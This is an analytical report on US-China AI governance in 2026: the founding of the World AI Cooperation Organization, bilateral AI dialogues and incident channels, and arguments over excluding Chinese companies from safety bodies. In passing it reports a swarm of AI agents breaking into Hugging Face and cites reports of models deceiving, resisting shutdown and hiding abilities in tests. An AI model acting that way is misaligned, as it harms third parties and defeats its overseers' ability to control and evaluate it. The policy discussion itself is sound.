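The World AI Cooperation Organization's first 29 signatories included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). Two weeks later, Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed at a joint ceremony (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica signed at about the same time (CCTV News, *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》*, 2026). By November, China's foreign ministry counted 38 founding members.

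Less is public about how WAICO will govern itself. Sun and Zhou write that the agreement covers WAICO's structure, decision-making procedures and membership qualifications. They mention sovereign equality and consultation among members, but no voting rules, so it is unclear whether China could block a decision or an applicant.

Every known member of WAICO is a country, and China has addressed its invitations to countries. The industrial cooperation that Sun and Zhou describe could give companies a role in WAICO's projects, but they do not mention company membership. On that evidence, neither Microsoft nor Alibaba could join. No American company is reported to have joined or asked to join, and the US government is not reported to have considered membership.

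WAICO has no company members of any nationality, so the common comparison between its lack of American companies and the Open Secure AI Alliance's lack of Chinese ones is misleading. Pax Silica, which also admits governments, is a closer parallel to WAICO.

### How open WAICO is in practice

China has long presented openness as the principle behind its AI diplomacy. In its Global AI Governance Initiative, which it submitted again to a UN panel in November 2025, it called for consensus through dialogue and for "open, fair and effective" governance (China (2025), in translation). Ma said that any willing government could join WAICO.

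The record so far supports the claim for countries. WAICO added members quickly after July, ranging from close partners of Russia to Brazil and Indonesia. Sun and Zhou say that membership does not affect a country's cooperation with third parties. If the agreement includes that provision, its position on rival memberships is the opposite of the one in the State Department's draft letter. Kazakhstan belongs to both WAICO and Pax Silica, and there is no sign that Beijing has objected.

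However, demanding exclusivity would hurt China more than it hurts the United States. Most WAICO members have reason to want both American chips and Chinese models, and many might not have signed if China had made them choose. China's tolerance may be due as much to its weaker bargaining position as to its principles.

The organisation's founding members "notably exclude" the United States, Britain and the EU, according to *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (Hajdari, 2026). China invited all countries, and nobody has reported that it turned one away, although the word "exclude" suggests a refusal. Many governments were evidently happy to attend the annual Shanghai conference without signing. It drew official representatives from 102 countries and international organisations, and 432 foreign guest speakers, according to *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global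 ties* (Shanghai Municipal Government, 2026).

They may doubt the organisation's independence. Hajdari reports that China is staffing it from its own ministries. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), citing the Chinese business magazine Caixin, describes WAICO as part of a push to shape technology governance outside the UN system. Chinese officials say it supports the UN, and Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. Both descriptions can be accurate, since an organisation can endorse the UN's goals without being under its authority.

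China's openness to other countries is also little evidence of how open its companies are. In the month Xi praised international cooperation in Shanghai, large Chinese companies declined to meet the American delegation and officials discussed limits on foreign access to models.

### A response to exclusion or a bid for influence

China may have built WAICO because the United States had shut it out of other groups, a view that Chinese state media encourage. *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's main newspaper, warned of an "AI Iron Curtain" in the week of the launch. *Economic Daily*'s *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026) argues that AI governance is fragmented and that developing countries are badly under-represented in it. The complaint about representation has some basis, since Kenya is the only African member of the institute network and Latin America has none.

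The other reading is that China wanted more influence over the rules and would have sought it anyway. In a roundtable published by an official Chinese journal, Gu Lingyu, an AI researcher at Peking University, said the country's voice in international rule-making "does not yet match its strength". WAICO's role in technical standards fits that ambition, and if other countries adopt China's standards, Chinese companies can also sell to them more easily.

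The two readings imply different sequences of events, so the dates help to choose between them.

| Date | Who acted | Step |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | United States | Restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China |
| October 2023 | China | Announces the Global AI Governance Initiative |
| November 2023 | Britain | Hosts China at the Bletchley Park summit |
| November 2024 | United States | Hosts the institute network's first meeting, without China as a member |
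| 23 July 2025 | United States | Publishes the AI Action Plan |
| 26 July 2025 | China | Proposes WAICO |
| 12 December 2025 | United States | Launches Pax Silica |
| 12 June 2026 | United States | Forces Anthropic to take two models offline |
| 17 June 2026 | China | Announces that it is speeding up work on WAICO |
| 16 July 2026 | China and other founders | Sign the agreement |
| August 2026 | United States | Draft letter on rival memberships becomes public |

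China proposed WAICO more than four months before the United States launched Pax Silica and over a year before the draft letter came to light, so the proposal cannot have been a reply to either. The Action Plan came out only three days before the proposal, which left very little time to design an international organisation in response. However, Chinese officials had known since January 2025 that Trump had ordered a plan, and they could guess its direction.

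The events of 2023 are stronger evidence for the second reading. China announced its governance initiative, which supported discussing an international AI institution within the UN, about two weeks before it attended the Bletchley summit. It was developing its own approach while Britain, a close American ally, was welcoming it. Hajdari makes a similar point about later years, when China took part in safety talks with Washington and co-sponsored a UN resolution on AI safety while building its own alliances.

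The dates are consistent with exclusion as a motive. American chip controls were a year old when China announced the initiative, and China was already outside the institute network when it proposed WAICO. Those experiences could have persuaded Beijing to set up a separate organisation in Shanghai instead of waiting for the UN, but proving that would take an account from inside the Chinese government.

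American policy was more visibly connected with the launch. The 2025 proposal did not win formal approval at the time, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. Xi promoted the idea again at the APEC summit that November. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department showed that it could cut foreigners off from American models overnight. On 17 June, as G7 leaders discussed giving "trusted partners" access to those models, Foreign Minister Wang Yi announced that China was accelerating work on the organisation and invited all countries to join (Stan (2026), in *China pitches free AI for the developing world*).

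Governments unsure whether they counted as trusted partners had a new reason to want another source of AI and a say in its rules. But China could hardly have drafted an agreement and found 29 signatories in the month between Wang's announcement and the ceremony, so it must have done much of the preparation earlier. American restrictions probably made WAICO more appealing to other countries, although the plan for a Chinese-led organisation already existed.

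## Effects on cooperation over AI safety

While China was preparing WAICO and the United States was enlarging Pax Silica, the two governments were planning talks on AI. Those talks are the easiest place to check whether American hostility towards Chinese developers has damaged cooperation over safety, because both sides announced the main steps. Contacts between companies and researchers are harder to follow.

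### The first dialogue

Trump and Xi discussed an official AI dialogue in Beijing in May 2026 but did not formalise it, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a DigiChina forum of specialists in US-China technology relations, called the promise of the new channels uncertain. But Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising.

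By July the plan was in danger. If Bessent had carried out his threat to sanction Chinese companies over distillation, Beijing would have had good reason to cancel. The September advisory against six Chinese developers added to the strain. Lim and Kok wrote that competition between the two countries had threatened to derail the dialogue.

The dialogue went ahead despite the advisory. On 20 September, 12 days after the advisory, Bessent met China's vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. China's commerce ministry, which had promised countermeasures earlier that month, confirmed that the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI. It was part of an eighth round of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

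Bessent proposed to China a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. He told reporters that moving towards more transparency between the two leading AI powers was very important, according to Sedensky (2026) in *Bessent*. The talks did not cover chip export controls, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Roytburg (2026) wrote in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Xi wanted those controls loosened more than almost anything else that week.

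### The September summit

Trump and Xi then met in Washington on 24 and 25 September. Trump had just told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On the morning of the summit, he posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Hours later, Xi stood beside him and spoke of a shared responsibility to keep AI under human control. Roytburg took this as an early sign that the administration's public stance did not fully match its private diplomacy.

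At first the summit seemed to have produced no formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*. Late that Friday night, however, the White House published a fact sheet listing two results, which Berkowitz (2026) describes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* as a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, due to meet again by November, and a communication channel for AI incidents.

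China's State Council confirmed both the next day, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House had said both sides agreed to call AI "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers, but the Chinese text still used "AI". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

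The governments did not explain what would count as an incident. In July, what Lim and Kok describe as an autonomous swarm of 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face. The attack was serious, but the agreement's published terms do not specify whether Washington would have to tell Beijing about a similar one, how soon, or in how much detail.

### Trump's October position and the Shenzhen meeting

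A week after the summit, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that the president had refused to cooperate with China on AI safety despite the progress with Xi. Trump also announced the voluntary accord with six American companies. He evidently preferred to let American companies adopt their own controls, but he did not withdraw from the dialogue or the incident channel.

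On 28 September, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said China was willing to continue exchanges with the US through their intergovernmental dialogue, but insisted that the UN should be the main channel for global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue's purpose in a speech on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of the technology. He also warned against illusions about the two countries' differences. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), it was still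 not public a week later who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

The United States took two unfriendly steps just before Trump and Xi's next meeting: the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November and the rule on remote access to chips on 16 November. China's foreign ministry said that day that it was still in contact with Washington about a summit (EconoTimes, *China Rejects Political Divisions in AI, Says U.S. Summit Talks Continue*, 2026). When the leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global regulation of AI and Xi called for cooperation on safety, as they had in September (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

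The meeting did produce one agreement on AI. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In November 2024, Xi and President Biden had agreed only that AI should not control nuclear weapons. The new understanding, as Bessent described it, covers any major military operation.

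BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a broader agreement on safety management. Bessent mentioned human involvement "and other safeguards" for military use but no wider deal, so the broader claim needs better support. His account also doesn't make clear whether the incident channel was working or the dialogue had held its second session. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

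### Whether the talks collapsed

Public accusations and tighter export controls had not ended the talks by early December 2026, despite fears that they would. The governments opened their dialogue after the distillation advisory, and their leaders met again after the new chip rule. However, analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the chip curbs to test the improvement in relations.

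The administration had not imposed any sanctions over distillation. It had reportedly delayed listing DeepSeek to avoid raising tensions with Beijing, and it may have held back on sanctions for the same reason. If so, American restraint helped the talks survive, and their survival doesn't show that sanctions would have been harmless.

The talks also leave out AI companies. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that private-sector involvement was a key missing element. American and Chinese developers know the most about how their own models fail. The announced agreements create a channel for communication between the two governments, but no new way for engineers at companies such as Moonshot and Google to warn each other.

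### Contacts between companies and researchers

Some of that contact happens informally. In October 2026 a delegation from Concordia AI, the Beijing organisation that attended the Bletchley and Seoul summits, visited OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco and briefed technical staff on China's approach to AI safety. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026), citing Politico, reports that the group also met technology companies in New York and Washington and spoke at an invitation-only AI conference in Berkeley. Google DeepMind has taken part in discussions that Concordia hosted.

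The visit shows that an American developer will receive a Chinese safety group during a campaign against Chinese AI companies. But Concordia does not compete with OpenAI, and the US agencies had not accused it of distilling anyone's models. Inviting Alibaba's engineers would have been a harder decision. The reported topics were also general, and there is no sign that anyone exchanged flaw reports or unpublished test results.

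Kwan Yee Ng, who runs Concordia's international work, said American researchers particularly wanted to know whether China would slow its development of advanced AI if the United States did the same. Trump resists a slowdown because he thinks it would help China catch up, which is a good objection only if China would keep going. Each side may be willing to slow down if the other does, but neither can act on that without some reason to believe the other would. A briefing from a non-governmental group can give researchers a sense of Chinese opinion, though it cannot commit the Chinese government.

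Scientists have also kept making joint statements. The first full edition of the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, came out in January 2025 and included experts from China. Chinese and foreign researchers signed the Shanghai Consensus on red lines that July. In April 2026, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Xue Lan of Tsinghua joined a public panel with the US senator Bernie Sanders. Zeng said there was no practical way yet to keep superintelligence safe enough, according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, a memo from MIRI, an American AI safety non-profit. These contacts help scientists agree on what the dangers are, but they are less useful to a developer that urgently needs to warn others about a particular model.

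### What has measurably changed

Accounts of the talks and visits describe meetings and promises but don't count joint safety papers, shared evaluations or incident reports, so they cannot show whether exclusion has reduced cooperation, or by how much. The new incident channel can't provide data until it is in use.

The closest measurement comes from ordinary software. The Atlantic Council's study found that some Chinese companies reported fewer flaws after the United States added them to an export-control list. This is better evidence of an effect than a membership list would be, because the study follows the same companies over time. However, it concerns export controls rather than exclusion from an AI alliance.

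Researchers could run a similar test for AI by counting the safety papers that Zhipu's staff wrote with American colleagues before and after the US added the company to its Entity List in January 2025. They would need to compare Zhipu with a developer not on the list, such as Moonshot, because travel advice and worsening relations could have reduced joint work at both. This method would not work for the alliances. The Frontier Model Forum has never had a publicly known Chinese member, so there is no earlier period of cooperation to compare with the present.

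The other observed effects are small and specific. Huawei lost access to FIRST's threat reports, some Chinese scientists stopped helping NeurIPS oversee reviews, and Chinese security companies stopped receiving advance warnings from Microsoft. People disagree about whether such losses have made a dangerous AI accident more likely.

### The argument that exclusion reduces safety

Supporters of cooperation rarely set out their reasoning in full, but it can be put as four premises:

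1. A dangerous AI model could come from either the United States or China.
2. The harm it did could reach people in the other country.
3. Preventing that harm requires tests and warnings that developers in both countries use.
4. Keeping Chinese companies out of AI security bodies makes it less likely that they will receive those tests and warnings, or contribute their own.

If all four are true, exclusion makes people in both countries less safe.

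Hardly anyone disputes the first premise, that AI models can be dangerous. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and Bessent spoke of "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using. According to MIRI, China's main standards body for AI and cybersecurity listed deception and autonomous disobedience among the dangers of AI models in September 2026, and covered industry reports of models resisting shutdown and hiding their abilities in tests.

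The United States and China have also both officially supported the second premise by signing the Bletchley Declaration, which describes many AI risks as "inherently international in nature". For example, someone in a third country can download an open-weight Chinese model and use it against an American hospital without either government knowing.

Sun Chenghao, a research fellow at Tsinghua University, gives the best defence of the third, an alert system. He told Lim and Kok that the two countries could set one up before they trust each other, as long as they acknowledge that they have weaknesses in common. Agreed contacts and a shared way of classifying incidents could help officials find out what happened before they mistake an accident for an attack. At the UN Security Council on 23 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for fast, shared incident reporting.

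The fourth premise is the most open to challenge. Chinese labs can already use published tests, as the Shanghai AI Laboratory did with the British institute's software, and urgent warnings could go through the government channel without any company joining an international body. Exclusion therefore does the most harm when useful information is unpublished and too detailed for diplomats to pass on, such as the Frontier Model Forum's warnings about capabilities that could help someone make a biological weapon.

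Sceptics can also reply that a seat would not make a Chinese company speak freely. China's rules forbid it to tell most foreigners about unpatched software flaws, and China's government does not always answer in a crisis. In 1999 American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after US planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. MIRI's memo offers some evidence that China is willing to cooperate, including Xi's July 2026 call for early warning and emergency response systems. But MIRI compiled the memo to make that case, and a leader's speech is weak evidence of what officials would disclose in a crisis.

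Many of those quoted in favour of cooperation are not asking for Chinese companies to be admitted. Sun, Xi and MIRI, for example, want governments to coordinate. The US and Chinese governments could do most of what they ask even if every American alliance stayed closed to Chinese developers.

### The argument that exclusion protects safety

The opposite case assumes that it matters who leads. According to Lim and Kok, Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued in a September 2026 essay that it would be very dangerous for everyone, including Americans, if China pulled ahead. Bessent made a similar argument after Shenzhen, calling an American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. If Amodei and Bessent are right, anything that helps a Chinese developer catch up adds some risk, even when the help was meant to make its models safer.

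Sharing safety work can help other developers improve their products. Evaluators have to learn how to draw out everything a model can do so that their tests don't miss hidden abilities, and developers can use the same techniques to get better performance. Discussing how a safeguard works also helps anyone trying to get around it.

Supporters of including Chinese companies have a good case for sharing some kinds of safety work. Knowing how to stop a model from explaining how to make a pathogen gives a company little commercial advantage, and a rival without that knowledge is more dangerous to everyone. Their case is weaker for sharing methods that reveal how a leading model was trained.

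A second reason for exclusion is that promises about what happens inside a laboratory are hard to check. A company can sign a pledge to stop training a dangerous model and then continue in secret. The Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments were slow even to publish the safety policies they had promised, but so were several signatories from other countries.

Trump still agreed with Xi on human involvement in military decisions, which outsiders would find just as hard to verify. Amodei told the Security Council that countries should begin with small agreements they could all accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then build ways to verify each other's commitments, and after that a global alert system.

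Some information is also easier to check than a promise. If Alibaba warned that a version of Qwen had a particular flaw, an American company could download the weights and test the claim the same day. A rule that admitted only trustworthy participants would keep out such warnings, which are useful even if the sender isn't trusted.

The third reason is speed, which is part of the appeal of the small groups that Helberg prefers. Ten governments signed the San Francisco Declaration while larger forums were still arguing about whether to have global rules. But an agreement among partners does not bind China, the country they are worried about. For risks that come mainly from American and Chinese models, the smallest useful group is the United States and China, which reached their understanding on military AI without any partners.

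In June, Amodei reportedly wanted a US-led coalition that left China out, but in September he asked the Security Council for rules that every country could accept. The two positions are compatible if the coalition decides who gets chips and advanced models while wider agreements cover a few catastrophic uses. Chinese companies could be excluded from Project Glasswing, for example, while the Chinese government joined a ban on AI-designed weapons.

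The interests of those proposing safety rules also matter. Roytburg points out that a few well-funded companies could most easily meet the extensive testing requirements that Altman and Amodei recommend. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told the same council meeting that the concentration of AI in a few companies and countries was a bigger risk than powerful AI itself. On his view, a safety regime that excluded open-model developers, including Chinese ones, could make AI more dangerous by concentrating it further.

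### Sharing some things and withholding others

The two arguments conflict less if an AI security body shares different kinds of information separately. Several existing arrangements do this, with or without Chinese companies as members.

| Arrangement | What the Chinese side can get | What it does not get | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-China dialogue | American practices for testing models before release | Relief from chip controls, which the first session left out | First session held in September |
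| Incident channel | Warnings of serious AI incidents | Any announced right to technical details | Agreed, but not known to be working |
| Institute network's guidance | Published advice on evaluating models | A part in writing it | Public |
| Microsoft's flaw-sharing programme | A general description when the patch comes out | Advance notice and exploit code | In force since 2025 |

A company alliance could copy this approach. It might let Alibaba help write a public test of whether models assist hackers and accept its reports about flaws in Qwen, but withhold information about unpatched flaws in other members' products. The leak-risk calculation also supports dividing the work this way. American members would face fewer export-control obstacles to most of this work.

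The most useful safety details are often too sensitive to share freely. If a Chinese lab found that its newest open model gave dangerously good advice on making a toxin, other developers would learn almost nothing from a warning that the model was "unsafe". They would want the questions that produced the advice so that they could test their own models, but those questions are dangerous too, and the lab might need official permission to send them abroad. Two companies that already worked together could agree on a safe way to share the questions, while officials using a new government channel would have to improvise one and then find the right engineers at each American company.

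A Chinese company might also refuse partial membership if it looked like second-class treatment, or if its government disliked the terms. It could still be worth offering, because the offer would have few downsides and the reply would help show whether Chinese developers want to cooperate with American ones.

### Countries asked to choose

Excluding Chinese companies affects other countries when the United States or China expects them to take sides, as the State Department's draft letter would have required. Some already resent it. At the Security Council in September, Pakistan, a founding member of WAICO, warned that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg interprets this partly as a complaint about American chip controls. A government that sees safety as a pretext for denying it technology is less likely to adopt safety rules from the country withholding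 that technology.

The choice may become hardest in Southeast Asia, where the United States and China are increasingly looking for AI partners, according to CNA's *US-China AI race* (2026). Singapore belongs to Pax Silica and the institute network, while Indonesia, Vietnam and Brunei have signed WAICO's agreement. If the two groups developed separate tests and reporting systems, neighbouring governments could receive different warnings about the same model, and a company selling across the region might have to satisfy both. WAICO has not yet produced a test of its own, so this is a prediction.

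Siding with the United States does not always bring better treatment. Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November, and the next day the Commerce Department named it as one of the places where sales of advanced chips would need additional licences. Other governments may conclude that if they gave up a Chinese partnership, they would lose something definite in return for uncertain access to American technology.
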